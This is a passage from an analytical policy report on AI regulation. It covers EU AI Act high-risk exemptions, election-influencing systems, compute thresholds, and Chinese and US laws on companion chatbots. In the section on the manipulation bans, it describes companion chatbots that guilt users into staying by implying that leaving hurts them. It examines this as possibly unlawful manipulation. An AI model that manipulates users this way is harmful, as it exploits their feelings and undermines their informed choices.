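Taken literally, paragraph 12 could make almost every general chatbot high-risk, including many that nobody uses for a listed purpose. Providers can avoid this by excluding the listed uses in all their documents, and most presumably will. The rule may therefore affect companies' documents more than their products. Clear exclusions still have some value, because they warn customers that anyone who ignores them takes on the duties for high-risk systems.

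### Exemptions for minor tasks

Some systems on the list have little effect on anyone. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. A provider can claim the exemption if the system does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned visa documents into searchable text;
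- it improves finished human work, such as by pointing out contradictions in an official's written decision;
- it compares finished decisions with earlier ones, such as by checking a teacher's marks for anomalies, and a person properly reviews what it finds;
- it prepares for an assessment, such as by finding the laws relevant to a benefit claim.

A "narrow procedural task" is much more limited than a narrow system's single task. The fraud score does only one thing, but it ranks claims by how suspicious they look, and the European Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as merely procedural. Even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the official who will read them does not qualify, though sorting school applications by the year group each child is applying for does.

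The exemptions thus depend on how much weight an output has in a decision, which is part of what makes a system influential, but not on how many people the system affects. The Commission's examples of procedural tasks include detecting incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant. If such a system handled 500,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly sent back 2 per cent of them, 10,000 people would wait longer for their money. The provider could probably still claim the exemption, because the Commission requires no separate assessment of risk once a system meets one of the four conditions.

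A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or likely behaviour. Most systems that score people do this, including the fraud score. A customs system that rates shipments by route and contents does not, because it evaluates goods. The rule applies even if the people profiled are not the ones the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters.

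Providers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one program extracts data from benefit claims, another compares each claim with similar ones, and a third arranges the claims in a queue for investigators. The first looks procedural on its own, but if the three together materially influence decisions about individual claimants, the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system. It would do the same with AI agents that pass work to one another.

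The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for that record, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The 2026 regulation kept the original Act's registration duty but removed from the public entry the summary of the provider's grounds for claiming an exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. A claimants' group could still look up which exemption a provider has claimed.

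### What high-risk status requires

The law firm Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) names risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration as the main duties. The provider of the fraud score would have to examine the training data for bias, document how the model works, and design it so that officials can understand and overrule its scores. The benefits office would have to monitor the system, tell claimants about its use, and assess its effects on their fundamental rights before first using it.

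In most areas, providers check their own compliance. According to the European Parliament and Council, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Annex III list that may need an outside assessment. Fines for companies can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a benefits agency could face no fine at all.

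### Systems meant to influence elections

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The aim, according to Recital 62, is to address undue outside interference with the right to vote and harm to democracy and the rule of law.

Two conditions apply. Electoral influence must be the system's purpose, and people must be directly exposed to its output. Voting behaviour includes whether people vote at all, so the entry covers a chatbot designed to keep a rival's supporters at home. Local elections count as much as European ones, and it makes no difference whether a party, an advocacy group or a company runs the system. These are some of the European Commission's examples:

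| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Party chatbot that argues with voters for a candidate or policy | Yes | It aims to affect how people vote and talks to them directly |
| System that targets political advertisements | Yes | It has the same aim, and profiling will often rule out an exemption |
| Tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and send | No | It only helps to prepare material |
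| Program that predicts which past donors will give again | No | Voters never see its output |
| Neutral chatbot about when and where to vote | No | It informs voters without trying to sway them |
| Tool that checks the tone of campaign texts written by people | No, exempt | It improves finished human work |

A campaign that uses the small model tuned to persuade therefore has the high-risk duties if the model talks to voters, but not if staff paste its messages into emails. Conversation seems to persuade more than a single message, which is some reason to be stricter about chatbots, but short messages from a model can also change opinions. Staff who read the text first may catch a false claim, but their approval doesn't make the text less persuasive.

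The last row of the table leads to an odd result. The tone checker is on the list but exempt, so its provider must document and register the exemption. The provider of a tool that writes the whole text has neither duty, because the Commission places that tool outside point 8(b) altogether. That provider has only the Act's separate transparency duties for AI-generated content.

The list doesn't cover persuasion unconnected with a vote, however effective it is. A charity could use a chatbot to collect petition signatures without any high-risk duties, even though chatbots clearly raised signing in the British experiments. A party's chatbot that argues for a housing policy would count, because the Commission assumes that the party ultimately wants votes. The draft requires a link to an election but doesn't specify how close the election must be, so it is less clear whether the same chatbot would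 count if a tenants' group ran it eight months before an election.

High-risk status also doesn't limit how persuasive a system may be. The Commission regards political persuasion as legitimate and says the high-risk duties are meant to make the systems used for it safe and trustworthy. One of those duties concerns accuracy, which could matter a great deal, since the methods that made chatbots more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments tended to make them less accurate. But the duty might require only that a chatbot perform as its provider specified, for instance by consistently arguing for the candidate it was built to support.

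### What election campaigners want changed

The European Partnership for Democracy had criticised point 8(b) before the draft appeared. It thought the requirement of intent was so hard to satisfy that even targeted political advertising might escape. In its response of September 2026, EPD welcomed the detailed examples and a scope much broader than it had expected. Besides its request about recommenders, it asked the Commission to:

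- include programs that analyse data on voters, if the results feed into messages or targeting;
- exclude systems that detect cyberattacks on election computers, and systems that maintain or verify lists of eligible voters;
- state clearly when a general-purpose chatbot counts, and which safeguards keep it out.

The request about voter data is hard to reconcile with Annex III, which excludes systems whose output people do not encounter directly. An analysis of voters normally goes to campaign staff. The Commission's rule on split systems could resolve this conflict in some cases. If one program selects the voters and another automatically sends them advertisements, the two could count as a single system whose output voters encounter directly.

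Excluding programs that manage voter lists is more questionable. If a program wrongly removes someone's name, that person can't vote, even though nobody has tried to persuade them of anything. EPD accepts that errors could affect participation but considers the task administrative. Such a program would probably be outside point 8(b) anyway, because nobody intends it to change turnout. The high-risk list would then not cover a clear case of administrative influence over an election.

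Whether a chatbot counts as a voter-advice tool affects far more people, and may matter more for elections, than all the rules on specialised campaign software. The draft excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice or offers only neutral facts about an election. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards can count as a voter-advice tool, but notes that the Commission never states this as a rule.

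### The bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability

The Act bans some kinds of influence outright, regardless of the model's size or whether the system's purpose is on the high-risk list. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists harmful manipulation and deception, and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, among the banned practices.

The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has four elements, and a system breaks it only if all four are present:

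- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The aim or effect must again be to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

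Because an effect is enough, a company can't defend itself just by showing that it meant no harm. This partly avoids the problem with Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires intent. But the word "purposefully" brings back some of the problem, because a model may have learned a manipulative technique that nobody chose.

The harm threshold excludes most everyday influence. Recital 29 of the Act refers to serious effects on physical health, mental health or finances, including harm that accumulates over time, and allows ordinary lawful advertising. If a chatbot talked someone into a slightly worse phone contract, the harm would not meet the threshold. Most political persuasion probably wouldn't meet it either. A person tricked by a chatbot into missing an election has lost something important, but a court might not consider this significant harm. A very small effect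 on each of 40 million people would be even harder to classify as significant harm, although Article 5(1)(a) does mention harm to groups.

### A companion chatbot under these rules

A companion chatbot is normally not high-risk, because none of the eight areas in Annex III concerns friendship or emotional support. The exception is a companion that recognises emotions from biometric data. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. A companion that detects sadness from how someone types would therefore be high-risk, while one that detects it from what they write would not, even though the text might well reveal more about the user.

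The two bans could apply to either companion, for example if the chatbot responds to a goodbye by implying that the user is hurting it by leaving, as some companion apps did in the study described earlier.

Making someone feel guilty in this way is plausibly a manipulative technique. A regulator would have a stronger case if the company had instructed the chatbot to do it than if the model had learned it from its training data. The strength of the case would be somewhere in between if the company knew about the behaviour and left it in place because it kept people talking.

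The regulator would then have to show that the reply impaired users' ability to make an informed decision. Data showing that people stay longer after such replies would help, but someone who stays for a minute out of politeness may still be making an informed decision.

Harm would probably be the hardest element to prove. Ten extra minutes a day add up to about 61 hours a year, but lost time alone is unlikely to count as significant harm. Evidence that the replies caused users to lose sleep, give up friendships or become depressed would be much stronger. The studies described earlier do not establish that companion chatbots cause these harms.

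The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers a 13-year-old more clearly than a lonely adult, because it lists age as a vulnerability but not loneliness. Isolation could arguably count as a specific social situation, though the recital's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. A companion app could therefore make millions of adults slightly more dependent on it without clearly breaking either ban, while an app whose design was likely to push a few vulnerable teenagers towards self-harm might break both.

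The technique behind the chatbot could also matter because, as the Commission notes in its draft, not all chatbots are AI systems. A program that showed the same fixed message whenever someone pressed "leave" might fall outside both bans, although consumer law could still apply.

Legislators recently adopted a rule on sexual images that depends less on a system's purpose. From 2 December 2026, the regulation by the European Parliament and Council prohibits providers from releasing systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This includes systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The manipulation bans contain no comparable duty to guard against foreseeable dependence.

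### Adding uses to the list

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Likely reach is one of the criteria for judging that risk. The European Parliament or the Council can block an addition by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

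This power could bring in some influential narrow systems. Suppose landlords across Europe began using one program to predict which applicants would be troublesome tenants, without assessing their credit. The essential services area has no entry for renting a home from a private landlord, so the Commission could consider adding one. It could not add companion chatbots this way, even if many people came to depend on them, because they belong to none of the areas. A feed ranker would fall under democratic processes only if its provider intended it for use in that area.

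The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review, records that many member states saw no need to amend the list of high-risk uses. They generally thought changes would be premature because the rules did not yet apply and the guidelines were not ready. That is reasonable, but the later start of the high-risk duties will also delay practical evidence of gaps. The Commission doesn't have to review the eight areas until August 2028, and it can't change the bans itself, only propose legislation to do so.

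### The timetable after the 2026 regulation

The EU published the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties only nine days before they were due to start.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules for enforcing those bans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
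| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The European Parliament and Council said the delay was mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the corresponding duties. In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service reported that one standard, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development.

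Systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 have to meet the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before then. A company could sell a program for screening job applications to one employer in November 2027, then sell the same version to 5,000 more over the following years, without having to meet the duties, however much the program's influence grew.

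Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply with the high-risk duties by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A city that starts using a fraud score in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before those duties apply, although data protection and equality law would apply throughout.

The classification guidelines are also late. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and took comments until 23 June. It had apparently not adopted a final version by early December, so it could still change its examples for elections or its rule on broadly marketed systems. The final guidelines won't bind the courts, but Jones Day expects the authorities that check AI products to use them as a benchmark.

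## Whether the gap is the threshold's fault

Thresholds based on generality or compute exclude the feed ranker and the benefit-fraud score, but a rule can exclude some systems and still serve its purpose. A threshold is at fault if it doesn't serve the purpose legislators set for it, or if it does but also weakens the rules for narrow systems or keeps legislators from writing any.

An article from the Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. Whether compute is an unsuccessful proxy depends on what it stands for. The US state laws are about mass casualties and very large property losses, and a fraud score is unlikely to cause either. The EU threshold is harder to defend on its own, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. Read alone, those words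 might seem to cover a program that wrongly stops thousands of payments, so the defence of the threshold depends on the rest of the Act.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler set out that defence in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They ask legislators to make five decisions: which risk to counter, which models could pose it, which measurable feature those models share, where to draw the line, and what to require above it. Compute enters only at the third decision. A legislator who starts with the risk that a model helps someone build a bioweapon may well end up with a compute threshold. But harmful and harmless benefit systems can use equally little compute, so a legislator who starts with the risk of benefits being wrongly stopped won't end up with one.

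Heim and Koessler also base what a compute threshold should require on how well compute tracks risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to mean more risk. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because each of these links is loose. In their view, crossing the threshold should mainly require the developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and it should be able to drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

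Two defenders of compute thresholds wrote in 2024 that most requirements in a full set of AI rules should not depend on compute. They never intended the threshold to find biased benefit scores. They assign discrimination in education, hiring and public services largely to rules about applications, and copyright and privacy to rules for all general-purpose models. Critics who point out that a compute threshold misses a biased fraud score are therefore repeating the defenders' own point.

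Frontier duties would also do little good if legislators extended them to the score. Under rules like California's, the vendor would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would assess whether the score could help someone make a nerve agent or could escape its developer's control, and report that it couldn't. It would also protect the score's few dozen numbers against theft. None of this would involve checking, as Amsterdam did, whether the score wrongly flags women more often than men. The duties would raise the vendor's costs without reducing the errors claimants face. The tests in the EU's Code of Practice are for models, so they also wouldn't show how a benefits office treats the people it flags.

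A possible compromise is a separate, lower threshold for narrow systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler think such a threshold makes sense only if risk rises strongly with compute in that field and a manageable number of developers exceed it, and they aren't sure that biology meets these conditions.

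Political persuasion looks like a worse candidate for a compute threshold, because compute only weakly predicts how persuasive a model is, and many groups can tune a small open model. Benefit scoring is an even worse candidate, since an agency can train a fraud-scoring model on a laptop.

### Narrow systems are easier to test

Wang and colleagues are much more critical of rules for models, but their reasons also weaken the case for widening the thresholds. Task-specific systems mostly help people make decisions. Programs that screen tenants, job applicants and borrowers therefore raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and one set of rules can address them all. A general-purpose model might screen tenants, write children's stories and debug software. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and compute, so rules for the model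 end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from the AI Act. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document known risks of bias in its training data. It doesn't have to predict how those risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, and probably couldn't.

A task-specific system is also easier to test. The developer sets aside past cases whose outcomes are known, runs the model on them and counts the errors. The test has an obvious target and covers a limited range of inputs, and another evaluator can repeat it. Tests of general models often use questions very different from the work people give those models, and results can change with the prompt or further tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that audits and impact assessments, which regulators developed for task-specific AI, don't transfer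 well to general models.

This partly supports the argument against thresholds, because it suggests that compute and size are poor indicators of most harms. But it also means that legislators already have suitable tools for many narrow systems and can require them without changing any threshold. Wang and colleagues see catastrophic risk as the main case where a technical proxy may be necessary, because waiting for the harm to appear could mean acting too late. A legislator could agree with all their criticisms and still keep the 10^26 threshold for that purpose.

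They are probably too optimistic about testing some narrow systems. Past data can show how accurately a feed ranker predicts replies, but finding out whether the feed makes readers more hostile requires a field experiment. Fraud scores are also hard to test, because the "known" outcomes are the judgements of earlier investigators, who may have been biased. Good results on past cases may also not carry over to new ones, as Amsterdam found.

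Wang and colleagues also warn that companies can avoid rules tied to a technique by switching to another. EU law on genetically modified crops targets those made with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky. The same could happen with the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which doesn't depend on compute. An agency could avoid the high-risk duties by replacing its learned fraud score with handwritten rules that flag nearly the same people.

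### Whether other rules are ready

Heim and Koessler's division of labour protects people only if the rules about applications exist and someone enforces them. In the EU these rules exist, but the high-risk duties will start 28 months after the duties for general-purpose models. In November 2025, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) reported that the code for general-purpose models was finished, while the Commission was still consulting on the high-risk rules and many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the Act.

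Colorado went further and repealed its 2024 law, which set broad rules for AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the governor signed a narrower replacement in May 2026, less than two months before the original was due to take effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties but drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Impact assessments are among the tools that Wang and colleagues consider well suited to task-specific AI.

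Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's frontier law. Large frontier developers will then have new duties in New York, while companies that use AI to make decisions about people in Colorado will have fewer duties than the state first planned.

Where rules for narrow systems are missing or weak, frontier thresholds are a poor substitute for a complete AI policy. These gaps don't show that the thresholds caused the weakness. Frontier law could weaken rules for narrow systems if it takes up legislators' and regulators' time, or if its definitions spread into laws about ordinary AI.

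### Crowding out

Frontier AI is getting political attention. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts three state laws, proposals from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for federal legislation, and many measures in Congress. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its proposal one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. This activity shows that the agenda is crowded, but not that frontier AI has displaced other issues.

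The best experimental evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses.

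The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the drop did not appear in the larger third experiment.

Reading five headlines is very different from spending a year drafting a bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

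Evidence about legislation is less systematic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. It notes, for example, that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024, when existential risk was already a prominent topic. Biden's executive order also combined reporting rules for very large training runs with measures on bias, fraud and job losses. Concern about one kind of AI risk may therefore draw attention to others. But these examples predate the state frontier laws, and they concern what politicians announced or passed, not what regulators later had time to enforce.

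Colorado's repeal and the EU's delay are consistent with crowding out, but both have other explanations. Byte Back mentions complaints that Colorado's original law was too broad, burdensome and unclear. When the European Commission proposed the EU delay, it blamed late standards and national authorities. The EU's high-risk rules also need action from 27 governments, whereas the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally, so the high-risk rules might have been slower anyway.

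Still, an official who spends a month on the code for frontier models can't spend that month on guidance for benefit systems. Several years of staffing and budget figures for both kinds of work would be much better evidence than surveys. Comparing states with and without frontier laws could also help, though three states are too few for a reliable result.

Limited staff is another reason not to put narrow systems under the frontier regulator. If a small team of specialists in cyberattacks and loss of control also had to review thousands of hiring and fraud-scoring programs, it might supervise neither those programs nor frontier models properly.

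### Copied definitions

The evidence that frontier definitions are spreading into general AI law is thin. Wang and colleagues give two examples of bills that confuse different kinds of AI. New York's A6453-B, the Assembly's version of the RAISE Act, defined AI broadly enough to include systems that make predictions or decisions, although its rules on the theft of model weights were clearly meant for generative models. New Mexico's HB 60 included systems that generate content in its definition, but it required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a fraud score and much less for a chatbot.

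Neither bill is an example of a frontier definition narrowing a law on ordinary AI. The New York bill is about frontier models but borrows a broad definition of AI.

Colorado's replacement law is a counterexample. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the law's definition as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce outputs such as predictions, rankings and scores. That wording fits a small fraud-scoring model as well as a large language model.

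The risk of copying is still worth avoiding, and careful drafting can avoid it. Sun and colleagues consider recommendation systems that a law might cover because of their effect on society, even if nobody can identify a distinct AI model inside them. They advise legislators to include such systems explicitly rather than stretch the word "model" to cover them.

### Regulating the developer

Some critics of compute thresholds would keep special rules for frontier AI but base them on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the trigger less often. A compute threshold can miss a hundred small models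 working together, and it doesn't depend on whether a company vets its staff or protects its research secrets. Under US law, regulators already supervise many banks as institutions, partly because bank products change quickly.

This would do nothing about a small vendor. A firm that puts $500,000 a year into developing a fraud score would spend one two-thousandth of the suggested threshold, and a city that buys the score may spend nothing on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

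Their definition of research also depends on generality, since spending counts only if its aim is a model that can "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks". A platform could spend $5 billion a year improving its feed ranker and remain outside the regime. If it also trained frontier models, it would be covered, and legislators could then add duties about its feed. But a rival that bought its chatbot from another company would escape those duties, even if its feed were equally influential.

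Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based rules mainly because they can cover too much. They discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs and services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. But they accept that assessments could be reasonable when an insurer uses AI to decide on claims or a bank uses it to decide on loans. Their criticism is therefore a much stronger reason to define the covered decisions carefully than to leave out decisions about benefits.

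Public agencies are already subject to a different kind of entity-based law. Administrative law, which Robodebt broke, applies to a benefits office because it is a public authority, regardless of its spending or software. Size is only one fact about an organisation that can trigger legal duties, and for a benefits office, its legal power over claimants is far more relevant.

### One instrument and the whole body of law

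A rule that doesn't apply to a system leaves a gap in one instrument, which can be deliberate and harmless, just as food-safety law doesn't cover faulty brakes. The whole body of law has a gap only if no rule in force gives anyone a duty that addresses the harm. Establishing this means checking every law that might apply in a particular place on a particular date, and what each one requires. A duty to publish a privacy notice, for example, does little for a claimant whose payments have stopped.

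The fraud score falls outside the EU threshold, but other parts of EU law still apply to it. Until the high-risk duties start, the main thing missing is a duty to test the score before anyone loses money. Lowering the compute threshold would not create that duty.

A companion app for adults that runs on a modest model comes closer to falling outside the law altogether, because its effects may be too mild for the AI Act's bans. Consumer and data protection law may still cover some of what the app does. But a threshold based on training compute couldn't single it out, because a homework tutor could run on the same model.

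## Thresholds based on reach, function or effect

Legislators need a trigger other than compute to cover a companion app without covering a homework tutor built on the same model. Some have used a service's number of users or its ability to sway the public. Others have used a system's function or how much its output affects decisions about people. Each approach raises the same questions: whether anyone can check the trigger before harm occurs, who holds the data, how easily a firm can stay just below the threshold, and which harmless systems the trigger would cover.

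### Counting users

A user count is simple to write into law, and the best-known example is the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users. A count identifies a service only after the service has grown. That delay is tolerable when harms are gradual, but not when a benefits program covers the whole country from its first day. The company also holds the data and often has a reason to undercount. Zalando, an online clothes shop, challenged its designation under the Act by disputing which visitors counted as users, and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025.

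Companies could also stay under a user threshold by dividing one service among several brands, unless the law counts the brands' users together. A weather app can have 50 million users and be harmless, so legislators usually apply a user count only to a named kind of service.

### Services that can sway the public

China comes closest to using influence itself as a trigger. Its 2022 rules cover algorithms that generate, recommend, rank or filter information, or that assign work such as deliveries. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the rules, every provider must explain the basic principles of its algorithm and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must also register the algorithm with the authorities within 10 working days of launch, submit a self-assessment as part of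 the registration, and carry out a security assessment.

The 2022 rules don't explain how to recognise such a service, but regulations from 2018 do. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), they list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and similar services, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could incite people to particular activities. In practice this is mostly a test of function, so a company can apply it before launch without measuring whether opinions changed. However, a forum for 300 gardeners would meet the test as easily as a national video app.

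A company must assess its service before launching it, and again when new technology or a marked increase in users significantly changes its capacity to influence the public. The regulations give no number for a marked increase. Local authorities or the police can also demand in writing that a company carry out an assessment, so even a small service may need one.

The assessment covers staffing, identity checks, records of what users publish, and arrangements for helping the police and state security bodies. A platform could pass it without testing how its feed affects readers' views, so the experiments on X's ranker would have been almost irrelevant to it.

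China's rules support the objection that an influence test can serve political control. The 2022 rules forbid companies to use algorithms to influence online public opinion, but also require them to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and display matching content on front pages and lists of popular searches. A company can therefore promote the government's position and comply, but may break the law if it promotes the government's critics. The China Media Project interprets the 2018 assessments as a way for the government to anticipate and neutralise shocks from new technology. Digital Watch's *China publishes new rules on algorithm recommendations* notes that the 2022 rules raised concerns about freedom of speech.

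A democratic government could use a similar trigger but require platforms only to publish measurements of their effects. That would remove the duty to promote official views, but officials would still have wide discretion over which platforms must comply. A threshold based on a fixed user count or a named function leaves them less room to single out a critic.

China has since extended this kind of test. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), ethics rules that took effect in March 2026 require outside experts to review algorithms able to guide "social consciousness". Developers can skip that review if they have already registered the algorithm under the earlier rules and registration included an ethics review.

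### China's rules on human-like AI

A separate set of Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction. The rules therefore cover a virtual girlfriend but not a homework tutor, even if both run on the same model.

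Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities:

- before launching such a service or adding such a feature;
- after new technology significantly changes the service;
- on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- when there are risks to national security or the public interest.

The first assessment is due before the service has any users, so a company that stops at 99,000 monthly users to stay under the user threshold avoids only a further assessment. Companies therefore have much less reason to stay below this threshold than below one that determines whether they are regulated at all. Commenting on the draft, Han Kun (2025) thought that launches and user counts would be easy to judge, but that companies could disagree about what counts as a significant change or a risk to national security.

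The duties address several behaviours that researchers have found in companion apps. Providers may not design a service to replace real relationships or induce dependence, and the chatbot must not keep the conversation going when a user asks to leave. Users who show signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members.

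An AI companion must also not produce content that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values", so it may respond very guardedly when a user complains about the government. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) thought the draft could significantly burden companies. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese journal article on the final version, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise its definitions and want it to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. The EU has tried to make a similar distinction between the provider of a model and the company that builds a product on it.

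### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

American states have also started to regulate companion chatbots by function, with narrower aims. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the first laws in New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws let users decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and requires companies to build social values into the product.

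California's SB 243 took effect at the start of 2026. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The law has three exclusions:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, internal research or technical help;
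- video-game characters that can discuss only the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must by default remind users known to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version required outside audits, but the California Legislature recorded that amendments had replaced them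 with self-reporting, and that the bill had lost some supporters because of this and other changes.

New York's first law, in force since November 2025, defines companions more narrowly. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Because the statute joins these features with "and", a company could argue that its app is no longer a companion once it stops asking unprompted questions, even if users remain just as attached to it.

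AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the duties of operators whose systems qualify. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer users to help, and must remind every user that they aren't talking to a human. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

California's definition is harder to avoid because it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than on a set of design features. But it may also cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which some people confide in and others ask for recipes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* warns that companion laws may cover more systems than operators expect. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an association of broadband companies raised the same concern about a later California bill and asked for New York's definition instead.

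New York has since moved in the opposite direction with a second law, which its governor signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it covers almost every chatbot. Operators may not offer 12 kinds of feature to a user unless they have established that the user is an adult. These include claiming to be human, implying a personal or professional relationship, flattering the user, and using personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

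Bots for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so the exemption still depends on generality. A homework tutor that can also chat about football would be covered, while one that refuses everything except algebra might be exempt, although the law doesn't mention education. The wording of the bans may also cause trouble. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the policy analyst Justine Gluck says it is unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A tutor that calls every wrong answer clever is probably flattering the pupil, but a "well done" for a right answer is harder to classify.

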